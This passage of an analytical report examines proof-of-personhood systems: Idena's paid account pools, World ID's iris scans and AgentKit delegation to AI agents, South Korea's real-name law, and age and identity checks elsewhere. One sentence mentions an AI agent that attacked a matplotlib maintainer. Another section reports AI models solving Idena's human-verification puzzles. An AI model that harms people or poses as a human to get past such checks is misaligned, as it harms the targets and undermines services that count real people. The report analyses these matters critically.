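| The 23 operators | at least about 40% | about 48% |
| The three largest of them | about 19% | about 24% |
| Accounts outside any pool | 27% | 18% |

The 23 operators were less than 0.6% of the network's separate participants. One of the three largest was Russian, one was Indonesian, and nobody has identified the third. A smaller Egyptian operator posted a video of children taking part. The true share of accounts under outside control was probably higher, because the researchers did not examine 84 smaller pools, which held another 21.5%.

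The evidence of common control is strong. Anyone can check the transactions, the Russian and Indonesian operators admitted paying people, and the result is embarrassing for the project's founder. The claim that bots did not get in is less certain, since it flatters the founder's design and the paper reports no test of it. It is still plausible for those years, because when Plesner and colleagues tried an older kind of image-recognition system on the puzzles, it got 62% right, below the 75% Idena required for an account to become "verified".

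It is also unclear how many of these people understood what they had given up. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that most did not, mainly because they found no advertisements for looking after people's keys and almost no complaints from people who felt cheated. But some members may have been happy to be paid without having to run a computer and exchange tokens for cash. According to the Russian operator, some who left later came back.

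### Keeping out bots and keeping out people who follow orders

Ohlhaver and colleagues distinguish between filtering out bots and filtering out "puppets", humans who act like bots because someone else controls their accounts. Idena seems to have filtered out bots but not puppets. For a survey or a vote, it hardly matters whether the puppets were willing. If one operator decides what 1,400 verified people answer, that operator's choice is counted 1,400 times.

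The pools had little power in Idena's own votes. In May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts held 61% of the accounts but only about 2.4% of the votes, because each pool had just one vote. Accounts outside pools had about 89%. The pool operators presumably accepted this because they wanted the money. An operator who wanted votes would have kept the accounts out of official pools so that they looked like independent people, so some of that 89% may have been under common control.

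The paper suggests giving more weight to proposals that win support from people who usually disagree, and less to agreement within one group. That might work, but it would require some information about who is connected to whom, which personhood credentials are designed to hide. The researchers found the 23 operators only because every payment was public. The study would have been impossible if the accounts had used unlinkable pseudonyms and the operators had paid in cash.

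### What it costs to rent people

In the months before May 2022, an account's reward was worth roughly $2 to $14 a round, for up to half an hour's work. At that price, renting 10,000 verified people would cost $20,000 to $140,000 a round. Idena never had more than 15,778 accounts, so this illustrates what an attack on a larger system might cost.

The real price could be much lower, because the reward went to the operator and nobody knows how much of it reached the people solving the puzzles. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate median wages of $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. Half an hour at those wages costs 36 cents to $1.09, so hiring 10,000 people for that long would cost $3,600 to $10,900, plus the recruiters' pay.

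Applied to the attacks described earlier, if one person could send one answer or comment, prices of $2 to $14 give:

| Attack | People needed | Cost of renting them |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the leader in a close election poll | 10 to 52 | $20 to $728 |
| Industry campaign against net neutrality | 8.5 million | $17 million to $119 million |

The net neutrality campaign cost $4.2 million, so requiring a credential would have made it at least four times as expensive at these prices. Finding 8.5 million people would have been a bigger obstacle, since none of Idena's operators seems to have had many more than 1,400 accounts. The cost of credentials is trivial for the poll.

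Repeated checks make a lasting attack more expensive. With a check every three weeks, an operator keeping 10,000 accounts for a year would have to pay about 17 times, for a total of $340,000 to $2.4 million.

### What was peculiar to Idena

Idena paid people for having an account, so an operator could cover wages from the network's own rewards and make a profit without deceiving any pollster or government. A credential that pays nothing would attract fewer operators, because an attacker would need another motive and a budget. But the problem could return wherever a service offers each person something valuable, such as a survey fee or a vote.

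The keys were also easy to copy. Once an operator had a person's key, the operator needed that person for only a few minutes every week or so. If a credential worked only with its holder present, an operator would have to pay for every use. That would be expensive for an account that posts all day but not for a single vote.

Other features would carry over to almost any system. Personhood credentials are supposed to enforce their limit partly through periodic checks, but Idena's checks did not stop the operators because the right person took part each time. Wages will also still differ between countries, so a reward too small to interest an American may be enough for someone elsewhere to organise hundreds of people.

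Ohlhaver and colleagues think that systems where people sell their accounts, as has reportedly happened with World ID, may be at an earlier stage. They think that once accounts become difficult to sell, operators start paying people to keep verifying themselves. This fits what happened at Idena, but Idena is only one case.

### Whether AI can now solve the puzzles

Plesner and colleagues tested AI on 11,674 puzzles from Idena's early rounds. Their best method used one model to describe each picture and another to choose the more sensible story.

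| Solver | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best single model (GPT-4 Turbo) | 77.9% |
| Five open models combined | 80.1% |
| Fifteen models combined | 85.2% |
| Idena's members | 95.3% |

Idena required a score of 75% for "verified" status, which gives an account a vote, and 92% over at least 24 puzzles for "human" status. GPT-4 Turbo could therefore already have reached the lower status if it had an invitation. To reach 92% on exactly 24 puzzles, a solver has to get at least 23 right. If mistakes are independent, the fifteen combined models would do this about 11% of the time, and an average member about 69%. The models' success rate is low, but it could be enough for someone running hundreds of bots.

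These models are several generations old, so their scores are a minimum for what AI can do now. Nobody seems to have published results for a 2026 model, and in August 2022 Idena started adding noise to the pictures to make them harder for software to recognise. Still, it would be surprising if current models could not pass. If they can, operators would no longer need to pay people, and an account would cost only the computing.

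The pools may have made the puzzles easier for AI to solve. In *IIP-7*, midenaio (2022) explains that large pools produced puzzles centrally for many accounts and often reused a template, such as a story about someone waking up, which AI could learn.

### After 2022

Idena responded to the pools by tying rewards to deposits. Members could now add to their deposits, and an account's share of certain rewards depended on its deposit raised to the power 0.9. Votes did not depend on the deposit.

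This greatly reduces the benefit of controlling many people. Under equal rewards, 1,000 accounts earn 1,000 times as much as one. Under the new formula, an operator who divides a fixed sum *S* equally among *k* accounts has a total weight of

*k* × (*S*/*k*)^0.9 = *k*^0.1 × *S*^0.9

With 1,000 accounts, that is only about twice the weight of a single account with the same money, since 1,000^0.1 ≈ 2.

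However, it also means that people with more money earn more. Before Idena changed the rewards for running a computer, midenaio modelled the effects using data from one round. In the model, the share of these rewards going to people running their own computers outside any pool rose from 5.5% to 21.6%. But more than two-thirds of those people had small deposits, and their average reward fell from 46 coins to 44. The average for the three people with the largest deposits rose from 49 coins to 3,655. Idena had made its pools less profitable largely by no longer giving each person an equal reward.

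The Indonesian pool and the unidentified network later collapsed. The new rules probably contributed, but the rewards had also been losing value, which would have hurt anyone who paid people in ordinary money. Idena as a whole shrank from its peak of 15,778 accounts in April 2022 to about 11,000 verified participants in July.

The project was still running in early 2025. That March, Gitcoin's *IDENA* (2025) recorded the approval of Idena's application to offer its test as evidence of personhood for Gitcoin Passport, a tool that other projects use against Sybil attacks. *Validated identities*, a page on Idena's website, still promises "equal mining rewards" and describes an identity that "can not be bought and sold".

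## World ID: iris scans, resale and delegation to AI agents

World ID requires applicants to have their eyes scanned in person, which should make it much harder to enrol twice than it was with Idena, whose puzzles could not show who was sitting at the computer. Sam Altman, Max Novendstern and Alex Blania founded the project, which launched in 2023 as Worldcoin and is now called World. It gave a cryptocurrency, WLD, to people who agreed to a scan. The company behind it, Tools for Humanity, makes the scanner, a football-sized sphere called the Orb.

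### From an eye to a credential

Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* and WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a chapter of the project's older white paper, describe most of the process:

1. The applicant downloads World's app, which holds a private key, and finds an Orb.
2. The Orb photographs the applicant's face and eyes and checks for signs of a living person.
3. Software in the Orb turns each iris into an iris code, a string of bits. Filters measure the texture at many points, and the bits record the result at each point.
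4. The system compares the code with those of everyone who has already enrolled.
5. If none matches, the system adds the applicant's public key to its list of valid keys.

Two scans of the same eye are never quite identical, so the comparison in step 4 measures the share of bits that differ. Codes from different eyes differ in about half their bits. In WorldDAO's illustration, adding heavy noise to an image changed less than a fifth of the bits in its code. The system sets a threshold between these levels and treats two codes as the same eye if the share of differing bits is below it.

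According to WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, World ID holders later prove membership with zero-knowledge proofs that different services cannot link to one another, much as in the personhood credential proposal.

### What World keeps

World says the Orb encrypts the photographs, sends them to the applicant's phone and then deletes its own copy. But the system still needs the iris code to recognise people who come back. At first Tools for Humanity compared the codes on its own server, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*.

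Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2025) describes a newer method, anonymised multi-party computation, which splits each code among several parties. To hide the number 7, for example, a system could send 52 to one party and 55 to another, and count only the last two digits of the sum, 107. Each party's number looks random, but together the parties can calculate whether two hidden codes are similar.

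Roberts (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, writes that the technology does not create a central database of individuals. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) argues that the iris code is still stored and processed somewhere, so thieves could steal it. The code is split into pieces held by separate parties, and a thief would need pieces from enough of them to rebuild it. This is much harder than breaking into one server, but the protection fails if enough of the parties work together.

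### Why false matches become more frequent

Iris recognition can make two kinds of error. In a false match, the system mistakes a newcomer for someone already enrolled and refuses an honest person. In a false non-match, it fails to recognise someone who has enrolled before and issues them a second World ID.

Only the first becomes more likely as the system grows. Each newcomer's code has to differ from every code already in the system, and each comparison is another chance of an error. If *p* is the false match rate for one comparison, the chance that the system wrongly refuses the *i*-th person is

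1 − (1 − *p*)^(*i* − 1)

This probability approaches 1 as *i* grows. Someone trying to enrol again can be caught only by a match with their own earlier scan, so their chance of success stays the same however many people enrol.

The system can treat two people as the same person if either eye matches, or only if both do. WorldDAO gives single-eye error rates for three systems. The last three columns below are calculated from those rates, assuming that errors in the two eyes are independent and that 18 million people have enrolled, about as many as World had in April 2026.

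| System | False match, one eye | False non-match, one eye | Newcomer refused, either-eye rule | Newcomer refused, both-eyes rule | Repeat applicant admitted, both-eyes rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Daugman's published results | 1 in 9 million | 0.014% | 98% | 1 in 4.6 million | 0.03% |
| A leading algorithm from NEC | 1 in 100 million | 4.5% | 30% | 1 in 560 million | 8.8% |
| Worldcoin's early cautious estimate | 1 in 1 million | 0.5% | Almost 100% | 1 in 56,000 | 1% |

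The either-eye rule, which rejects an applicant if one eye matches an existing record, does not work for billions of people. WorldDAO concludes that a system of that size has to require both eyes to match, although this makes it easier to enrol twice, because a repeat applicant gets through if the system fails to recognise one eye.

The number of people wrongly refused is roughly *p* × *N*²/2 after *N* people have enrolled, as long as *p* × *N* is small. Doubling enrolment therefore quadruples the number of wrongful refusals. At a billion people, the both-eyes rule would have wrongly refused about 6,000 with Daugman's error rates and 500,000 with the cautious estimate. The real numbers could be higher, since a blurred photograph might affect both eyes at once.

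Daugman, who invented the standard method of iris recognition, argues that a growing database need not produce more false matches, because the operator can tighten the threshold for a match. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* gives the odds of a false match as 1 in 4 million if the system accepts codes that differ in up to 33% of their bits, and 1 in 13 billion if it accepts only 29%. With one eye and a billion people enrolled, the stricter threshold would still refuse about 7% of newcomers. Tightening it further, or using both eyes, reduces that share but lets more repeat applicants through.

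These are not measurements of the Orb in use. The older white paper put World's performance close to Daugman's, and *IRIS Performance Card* compares World's open-source software with commercial algorithms on test images from 2005. In 2013, an independent test by the US standards institute NIST found that some algorithms missed fewer than 1.5% of people when searching 1.6 million irises, and missed about half as many when they used both eyes. That makes a miss rate of around 1% plausible, and Tools for Humanity could confirm or refute it by letting outsiders test the Orb on people who have already enrolled.

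### Size, and who is using it

InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026) reports that World had verified nearly 18 million people by April 2026, less than 2% of its goal of a billion. At the average rate since 2023, reaching the goal would take about another 150 years. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) says World has struggled to convince ordinary internet users to sign up. Tools for Humanity began laying off staff in June, and InternetUA reports that the heads of information security and of legal affairs and privacy had left in the preceding months.

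The company has had more success finding services that will accept the credential. The dating app Tinder shows a mark on verified profiles, and the band Thirty Seconds to Mars plans to reserve some tickets on its 2027 tour for verified humans. Tools for Humanity says people have used World IDs more than 450 million times (quoted in TechIntelPro's *World ID scales proof of human across digital platforms in AI era*). That averages about 25 uses per person, though use presumably varies widely.

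In October 2026 World began selling to employers. It made World ID for Zoom generally available to business customers on 18 October and announced a package for banks at the same time. According to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026), the package combines three existing products: the World ID app, the Zoom check and a tool for AI agents.

Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call*, lists the Zoom product's first partners as Bain Capital, OpenExchange, Outtake, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds. World named no bank as a customer. Two of the partners have a financial interest in World's success. Pantera led a $52.5 million purchase of WLD in July 2026, and Bain Capital's crypto arm joined that purchase after buying WLD in a $135 million sale in May 2025. The launch is therefore weak evidence that companies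 with no stake in World want the product.

### What the Zoom badge proves

The Zoom check compares the face photographed by the Orb, a new selfie from the app, and frames from the video call. If they match, a badge appears beside the participant. World promotes the check by citing the case of an employee at the engineering firm Arup who transferred $25.6 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake.

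Zoom says only that the badge shows a participant is human and matches their enrolment. Roberts writes that it shows participants are who they claim to be, which seems too strong because the Orb does not need to know anyone's name. A criminal with a genuine World ID would also match their enrolment, so the company still has to check that the Zoom account called "Finance Director" belongs to the finance director.

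The badge also stays on the account for 24 hours after one check by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. Someone who took over the account during that time could presumably appear with the badge without passing a check themselves. Zoom lets the host request another check during the call, which would be sensible before a transfer as large as $25 million.

### Lending a World ID to an agent

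Tools for Humanity launched AgentKit in March 2026 to let World ID holders delegate to AI agents. According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*, the holder connects their proof to a service called ToolRouter, generates an API key (a password for software) and links it to an agent such as Claude Code or Codex. When a website requires it, the agent presents a proof that a unique, verified person authorised it, without revealing who that person is.

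World tested this in June by offering 500 hats, at most one per verified human. AI agents found the shop, applied a discount and placed the orders. All 500 hats were ordered, and nobody got a second one by running several agents. This shows that the limit works when people have little reason to get around it. Concert tickets would be a much harder test, because touts can make enough money to pay other people for the use of their World IDs.

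Payments alone would not limit how much each person can take. AgentKit works with x402, a system that lets agents pay small sums for access to websites. A World Foundation engineer points out in DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human* that agents able to pay could still buy up anything scarce. A limit per person stops a rich buyer from outspending everyone else, unless that buyer also pays for the use of other people's World IDs.

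With a proof like this, matplotlib could have blocked the person behind the agent that attacked its maintainer, though the maintainer would still have had nobody to sue. The proof shows only that a person is behind the agent. The agent may have done all the work, and the person may not have read the code or even known that the agent sent it.

Tiago Sada, the chief product officer at Tools for Humanity, compares delegation to giving an agent "power of attorney" (quoted in Emelia's *World AgentKit Explained*). The comparison is partly misleading, because someone who signs a contract with an attorney normally knows whom the attorney represents and can hold that person to it, while AgentKit deliberately hides the person's name. An engineer who seals a machine-made drawing is identified by the seal and must also understand the drawing.

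How much this matters depends on what the agent does. A hat shop loses nothing if an agent fills in the order form. A pollster who accepted AgentKit proofs, however, could collect 1,000 answers from the agents of 1,000 different people without learning what any of them think. *Position*, a 2025 conference paper on delegation to AI agents, argues that agents should identify themselves as AI and carry explicit permissions. The pollster could then refuse them, but still could not detect a person who copied an agent's answers into the survey by hand.

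### Selling and renting World IDs

In their study of Idena, Ohlhaver and colleagues mention reports that people have sold World IDs, but nobody seems to have published a reliable count. INSS's *The Orb's Eye*, from the US National Defense University, warns that states or criminals could also acquire World IDs covertly from people who don't know what they are giving away. An iris scan doesn't prevent sales or covert acquisition, because it happens once and the resulting key stays on a phone that someone else can hold.

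World's main countermeasure is Face Auth, which it first tested in September 2024. The app compares a new selfie with a signed copy of the Orb's photograph stored on the phone. A buyer with a different face should fail, unless the seller is present or the buyer can fool the camera with a fake video. The check only helps at services that use it, and each check adds a step for honest users.

Letting people replace their keys could also discourage resale. ForkLog's *World Unveils Major World ID Protocol Update for the AI Era* describes an April 2026 update that moved World ID to accounts whose keys can change. If a seller can return to an Orb, prove they are the same person and cancel the old key, a buyer has little reason to trust the seller. Idena used a deposit for the same purpose, but it failed because operators paid people to keep taking part. Face Auth would not stop that either, since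 the right person would be holding the phone.

AgentKit may make renting easier. If a holder needs to link an agent only once, an operator could pay the holder for a few minutes of their time and then run the agent for much longer. Websites could reduce such renting by asking for a fresh selfie before important actions, but that would remove much of the convenience of having an agent.

### Regulators and the price of consent

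Regulators have objected to how World gets people's permission as well as to what it collects. Torpey reports most of these decisions:

| Place | Date | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal | March 2024 | Halted data collection | Complaints about children's data and about withdrawing consent |
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Ordered scanning to stop | Collection of face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive" |
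| Kenya | May 2025 | High Court ordered deletion of biometric data | WLD payments had induced consent |
| Indonesia | May 2025 | Suspended the project | Public complaints |
| Philippines | October 2025 | Issued a cease-and-desist order | Tokens were "undue influence", which made consent invalid |

South Korea also fined the project in September 2024, according to Biometric Update. Action in Spain, Germany and the Philippines was continuing in April 2026, as The Next Web's *Zoom partners with Sam Altman’s World* (2026) reports.

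World's usual replies concern privacy. Sada says that people don't have to give Altman or anyone at World their photo, and that "Everything is open source and auditable". This partly answers Hong Kong's complaint about collecting too much, though the Orb still has to take the pictures. It does not answer the complaints from Kenya or the Philippines, since good encryption does not make consent any more valid if someone agreed to a scan because they badly needed the money. In May 2025, before the Philippine order, World was also pointing out that only Hong Kong had banned it completely, according to Biometric Update's *Proof of personhood protocols jockey to establish networks of ‘verified humans’*.

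The payments are now worth much less, since WLD has fallen about 95% from its peak. Employees may also feel pressure to enrol at work. World offers to put an Orb in a client's office for any employee to use, and some people would find it harder to refuse their boss than to refuse a few tokens. A company could avoid this by letting staff confirm sensitive transfers another way, such as by calling a known number.

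Deleting iris codes conflicts with the purpose of the system. If World erases every trace of a person's code, that person can enrol again as somebody new, but if it keeps the code, the person cannot fully withdraw. In December 2024, Bavaria's data protection authority, which oversees World in the European Union, ordered it to provide deletion that complied with EU law. World appealed, arguing that its new method had made the codes anonymous. Even if a court agrees, a person who wants to leave may still want the remaining data deleted. World could respect that wish by deleting the code and cancelling the credential together, but someone banned from a service could then enrol again and return.

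### People who cannot use an Orb

Only about 1,000 Orbs existed in March 2026, according to a summary of Ars Technica's *World ID wants you to put a cryptographically unique human identity behind your AI agents*. That is one for every eight million people, and applicants also need a smartphone. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* mentions temporary and mobile Orbs, which could help people in small towns. But someone who has to travel a day to reach an Orb could lose a day's wages, even if the credential is free.

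Forrester also notes that eye disorders may make iris recognition less accurate, and that alcohol may cause false rejections by widening the pupils. The effect of alcohol is temporary, but people born without irises can never provide a usable scan. The error rates in the table above exclude them because those rates cover only comparisons between usable scans.

World has also introduced sign-in options that do not use biometrics. These would make the system fairer, but they weaken the limit per person unless World can tell when someone has enrolled both ways, for example once with an iris scan and once with a passport. World does not seem to have published how many people its Orbs turn away, or how many of those had never enrolled before.

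### Buterin's assessment

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wrote *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023) when Worldcoin launched. He saw risks in every method but thought proof of personhood extremely valuable. His main worries about biometric schemes included privacy, access and centralisation.

Privacy has probably improved most since then. Splitting the iris codes among several parties protects them better than keeping them on one company's server, and replaceable keys limit the damage from a stolen phone. Access has improved less, judging by the number of Orbs.

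Centralisation remains the hardest problem, because every service has to trust the Orb. Cryptography can prove that a key is on the list, but not that the Orb that approved it scanned a human eye. A manufacturer could secretly build Orbs that approve people who do not exist, and a criminal might alter one. INSS lists compromised Orbs among its concerns, and placing Orbs in clients' offices gives more people a chance to tamper with them. Publishing the software helps only if outsiders can check that each device runs it.

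Buterin expected that without proof of personhood, the internet would rely more on centralised identity systems, money, small closed communities, or some combination of these. Some of the places described earlier fit that prediction. Ghostty takes code only from people its maintainers have vouched for, and websites can now charge agents for each visit through x402. Centralised identity checks are older, as South Korea required large websites to verify their users' real names long before chatbots could pass for people.

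## Laws that require identity checks: South Korea's real-name rule and its successors

World ID is voluntary, and people who distrust the Orb can avoid services that ask for one. An identity mandate removes much of that choice by legally requiring a service to check who its users are, or a fact about them such as their age. South Korea imposed one on its largest websites from 2007 to 2012 to reduce abuse, libel and the spread of illegal information. The law had nothing to do with machines, but it is the best-studied test of whether people behave better when they know that somebody can trace them.

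### What the law required

Around 2005, anonymous users revealed the identities of several South Koreans and attacked them online. After one woman refused to clean up after her dog on the subway, people identified her within days. A series of celebrity suicides, which many blamed on malicious comments, added to the pressure for regulation (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*). The government had already begun checking the names of people who commented on elections. In January 2007 it extended the checks to large websites in general, starting that July.

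According to the Constitutional Court of Korea's judgment on the law, *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5*, the duty first applied to portals and video-sharing sites with at least 300,000 users a day and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. Blogs, members-only sites and social networks were exempt because the regulator considered them private.

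Before someone could post, the site had to confirm their identity. The law allowed checks by fax or in person, but most sites paid a credit-rating agency to match the person's name with a resident registration number (the 13-digit number that every citizen has), a mobile phone or a credit card. Users could still post under a nickname. The site had to keep the identity data for as long as the post stayed up and for six months afterward.

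### Swearing before and after the law

For *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim collected more than two million posts from a politics forum on one of the country's largest portals, where people used nicknames. They also collected posts from a newspaper's forum that had always displayed real names. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words, or any of 52 slanderous expressions such as vulgar nicknames for politicians. They compared the 60 days before and after the law took effect with the same months of 2006, when there was no such law.

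| Share of posts with a swear word | 2007, before | 2007, after | 2006, earlier period | 2006, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics forum, everyone | 5.2% | 3.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Politics forum, one post a month | 19.0% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Politics forum, over 15 posts a month | 2.1% | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Newspaper forum, everyone | 4.7% | 4.7% | 6.9% | 5.2% |

In 2007, the share of swearing on the politics forum was 37% below the 5.9% it would have reached if it had risen by 0.7 percentage points, as it did in 2006. Slanderous expressions also became less common. The newspaper forum, where the law changed little, showed no improvement.

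The heaviest users, fewer than 200 people a month, wrote more than three-quarters of the politics forum's posts, and the share of their posts containing swear words halved. If a handful of them had left or lost interest in an argument, the total could have changed considerably.

Cho and Kim therefore also followed individuals. Of the 199 people who swore in the month before the law, 31.7% swore again in the month after it, compared with 30.2% in 2006. People who swore were no less likely to do it again, so the overall fall must have come from people swearing less often or from a change in who was posting. Cho and Kim report that the lightest users swore much less after the law and the heaviest much more, but they compared each group from 2007 with all users from 2006. That difference could exist without the law, because someone who posts once a month has little opportunity to swear twice.

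A bigger problem with treating this as a test of identity checks is that most large Korean sites already verified people when they signed up. Cho and Kim mention this in a footnote, and add that existing members did not have to do anything new. Many people on the politics forum may have been as traceable in June 2007 as in August. For them, the change was probably the publicity and the fear of prosecution, and such fear can wear off.

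### The regulator's 0.9-point fall

The Korea Communications Commission, which regulated the sites, found a much smaller change. According to Global Voices' *South Korea*, malicious comments made up 13.9% of messages on internet forums in 2007, and the share fell by 0.9 percentage points in 2008. Poynter (2012) quotes a TechCrunch article that reported this as a decrease of "0.9%". The relative reduction, from 13.9% to 13.0%, was about 6.5%, which is still small but roughly seven times what that wording implies.

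The dates explain part of the difference from Cho and Kim. The law was already in force for the last five months of 2007, so the regulator was comparing a partly regulated year with a fully regulated one. Suppose the whole effect arrived at once, the 2007 figure covers the full year, and people posted equally often in every month. If *x* is the share of malicious comments before the law, then

(7/12) × *x* + (5/12) × 13.0 = 13.9

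This gives *x* ≈ 14.5, so the true fall would be about 1.5 points, or 11%. That is still far from 37%.

The rest probably comes from what each counted. The regulator looked at forums generally, while Cho and Kim studied one politics board. A comment can also be malicious without containing a word from a list, and someone worried about prosecution can drop the swear word and keep the insult. The regulator had no comparison year either. If malicious commenting would otherwise have increased in 2008, its figures understate the benefit.

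In a third study, *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of the Real-Name System*, Woo, Nah and Choi (2010) found that the numbers of posts, comments and participants fell after the law and that people deleted more of what they had written, but slander and swearing in posts did not decline. Cho and Kim point out that this study had a small sample and covered only ten days on each side of the change. Together, the three studies support at most a modest reduction in crude language, and they do not show whether victims suffered any less.

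Even that may not require displaying names to other readers. Before the law, swearing was nearly as common on the newspaper's real-name forum as on the politics forum. According to Poynter, the comment company Disqus reported that its best comments came from people with pseudonyms, though Disqus sells a system that allows them. Public comment histories are not a reliable remedy either. *Effects of Comment History Disclosure on Portal News Comments* (Lee and Bang, 2021) found that comments on the portal Naver became longer but no better when readers could see each commenter's past comments.

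### The theft of 35 million people's data

In 2011 hackers stole the personal information of about 35 million people, more than half of South Korea's population, from SK Communications, which ran the social network Cyworld. Critics blamed the real-name law for making Korean websites attractive to thieves.

The law was only partly to blame. The regulator exempted social networks such as Cyworld. The law would have covered the public boards on Nate, a large portal that SK Communications also ran, but it required checks only on people who posted, and far fewer than 35 million people are likely to have posted on one company's boards. Most large sites were already collecting registration numbers at sign-up before 2007, so the company would probably have held most of this data even without the law.

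However, the law did not let a site simply delete its posters' identity data to reduce the damage from a future theft. The site had to keep the data for as long as their comments stayed up and for six months afterwards. A law could have required the check and forbidden the storage, but then the police could not have traced anyone. The storage was part of the law's design, because the threat of being traced was supposed to make people behave.

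### Why the court struck it down

The law's opponents included three people who had tried to comment anonymously on YouTube and two Korean news sites, and an online newspaper that had to verify its readers' identities. On 23 August 2012, all eight judges of the Constitutional Court ruled in their favour.

The court accepted that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim. It also rejected the claim that the law was censorship in advance, because nobody examined posts before they appeared. But according to CYRILLA's summary, *Identity Verification System on Internet*, the court found that the government could pursue the same aim in ways that restricted speech less, and that the law affected a very large number of people. The judges found no proof that libel or false rumours had declined. They held that anonymity should be "strongly protected for its constitutional value" even if it has side effects,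 because it lets people criticise majority opinion without giving in to pressure.

They also noted that users were moving to foreign sites. In 2009 Google had refused to check the names of YouTube users. It instead switched off uploads and comments for people whose country was set to South Korea, who could get around the block by changing the setting. The regulator then exempted YouTube, which left Korean companies paying for checks that their largest competitor avoided. Popular commentators and critics of the government also moved to services such as Google and Twitter, so the sites with checks lost some of the people who most wanted anonymity.

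It is hard to tell how many others stopped speaking. Cho and Kim conclude that the law did not reduce participation in the long run, because posts on the politics forum more than doubled over six months. But those months included a presidential election campaign, which would have brought people in anyway. They also found that only 31.2% of the people who posted on the politics forum in the month before the law posted again in the month after, compared with 37.4% in 2006. On the newspaper forum, where names had always been visible, the share rose from 42.6% to 53.9%. The law may have driven some people away, though a change in the news could have had the same effect.

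### Elections and public message boards

The 2012 decision left the older election rule in place. During campaigns, news sites still had to verify the name of anyone who posted support for or opposition to a candidate or party, and to delete posts without a verification mark. The court struck down this rule too in January 2021, in *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). It reasoned that people would censor themselves for fear of political retaliation when political speech matters most. It also reasoned that the authorities already had other ways to identify people who broke election law, so checking everyone treated most anonymous speakers as potential criminals.

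Three justices dissented because they thought the rule protected anonymity well enough, since readers saw only a mark showing that the name was verified. This did keep writers anonymous to other readers, but that is little reassurance to someone who fears the government.

In December 2022, however, the court upheld identity checks on message boards run by public bodies, by five votes to four. The complainant in the *Case on Identity Verification System on Message Boards of Public Institutions* (2022) had tried to post on boards belonging to the National Human Rights Commission and a Seoul district, among others. The majority argued that these boards deal with public matters and need to be credible, that no public body has to run one, and that people can criticise public bodies anonymously elsewhere. The four dissenting justices replied that anonymity deserves more protection when people address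 the state. They would have allowed checks for specific purposes, such as petitions, under separate laws.

Despite the 5:4 split, the complainant was two votes short, because the court needs six votes to strike down a law, as Choi explains in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

The dissenters' distinction is useful for public consultations. A petition that triggers a response after a certain number of signatures needs some kind of identity check because it has to count people, but a discussion board that collects complaints about a bus route does not need one.

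The public has been more supportive of these laws than the judges have. In a November 2020 survey of 1,000 adults, 80% supported a real-name system and 9% opposed it (Shin, 2021, *Controversy brews over online quasi-real name system*). The survey question described the system as a way to prevent malicious comments, but there is only weak evidence that it does so.

### Age checks in Britain and Australia

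Most new mandates in democracies require checks of age rather than identity. Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required sites to keep children away from pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Adults can prove their age with a face scan, a bank or phone record, or an identity document. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. These platforms may ask for a government document only if they also offer another way to prove age.

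Early numbers from both countries measure activity more than safety. Pornhub's owner said its British traffic was down 77% by October 2025. The company opposes such checks, and some of the missing visitors were probably using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a person appear to be in another country. Proton, which sells a VPN, reported that hourly British sign-ups rose by more than 1,400% when the rules began. The surge later subsided, so part of it may have been curiosity.

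In Australia, platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the law's first weeks. The country has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so either many children had more than one account or the total included some older people's accounts by mistake. The count does not show how many children opened new accounts. To judge whether the law works, researchers would need to ask a representative group of children what they still use and how they are doing, ideally with a comparison group in a similar country.

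Age checks also create new collections of documents to steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers had accessed a contractor's records and might have seen identity photos from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. The risk is greater if one company does most of the checking. Porcelli cites research on American states with age-check laws, where a single provider serves over 60% of the sites that verify. The provider often requires a face photo, an identity document and the name of the site the person wants to visit. A thief could blackmail somebody much more easily with all three than with a list of names alone.

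### China's internet identity

China has required online services to collect users' real identities for years, and its newer system changes who holds the data. Since July 2025, people have been able to register with a government app using an identity document and a face scan. They receive a code and a digital certificate that let them log in to other services without giving each one their name and number. The system is officially voluntary, and the government presents it as protection for personal data.

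Giving shopping and video sites a code instead of an identity number could well provide some protection, because a theft from any one site would do less harm. But the state issues the codes and can connect them to people, and a central service is well placed to see which sites a person uses. That service also becomes the most valuable target for a thief. For a critic of the government, one official record of all their accounts is worse than fragments scattered among companies. I know of no published measurement of whether the system has reduced data theft, abuse or false accounts.

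### Europe's wallet and its planned age rules

European Union countries have until the end of 2026 to offer residents the digital identity wallets on which the Clear Human Web would rely, and there are no results to measure yet. The wallet is a general tool for proving facts about oneself to governments and businesses. It is free and voluntary, and EU law protects people who do not use it from being refused goods or services, according to epicenter.works' *Analysis of Privacy-by-Design EU Legislation on Digital Public Infrastructures* (2024).

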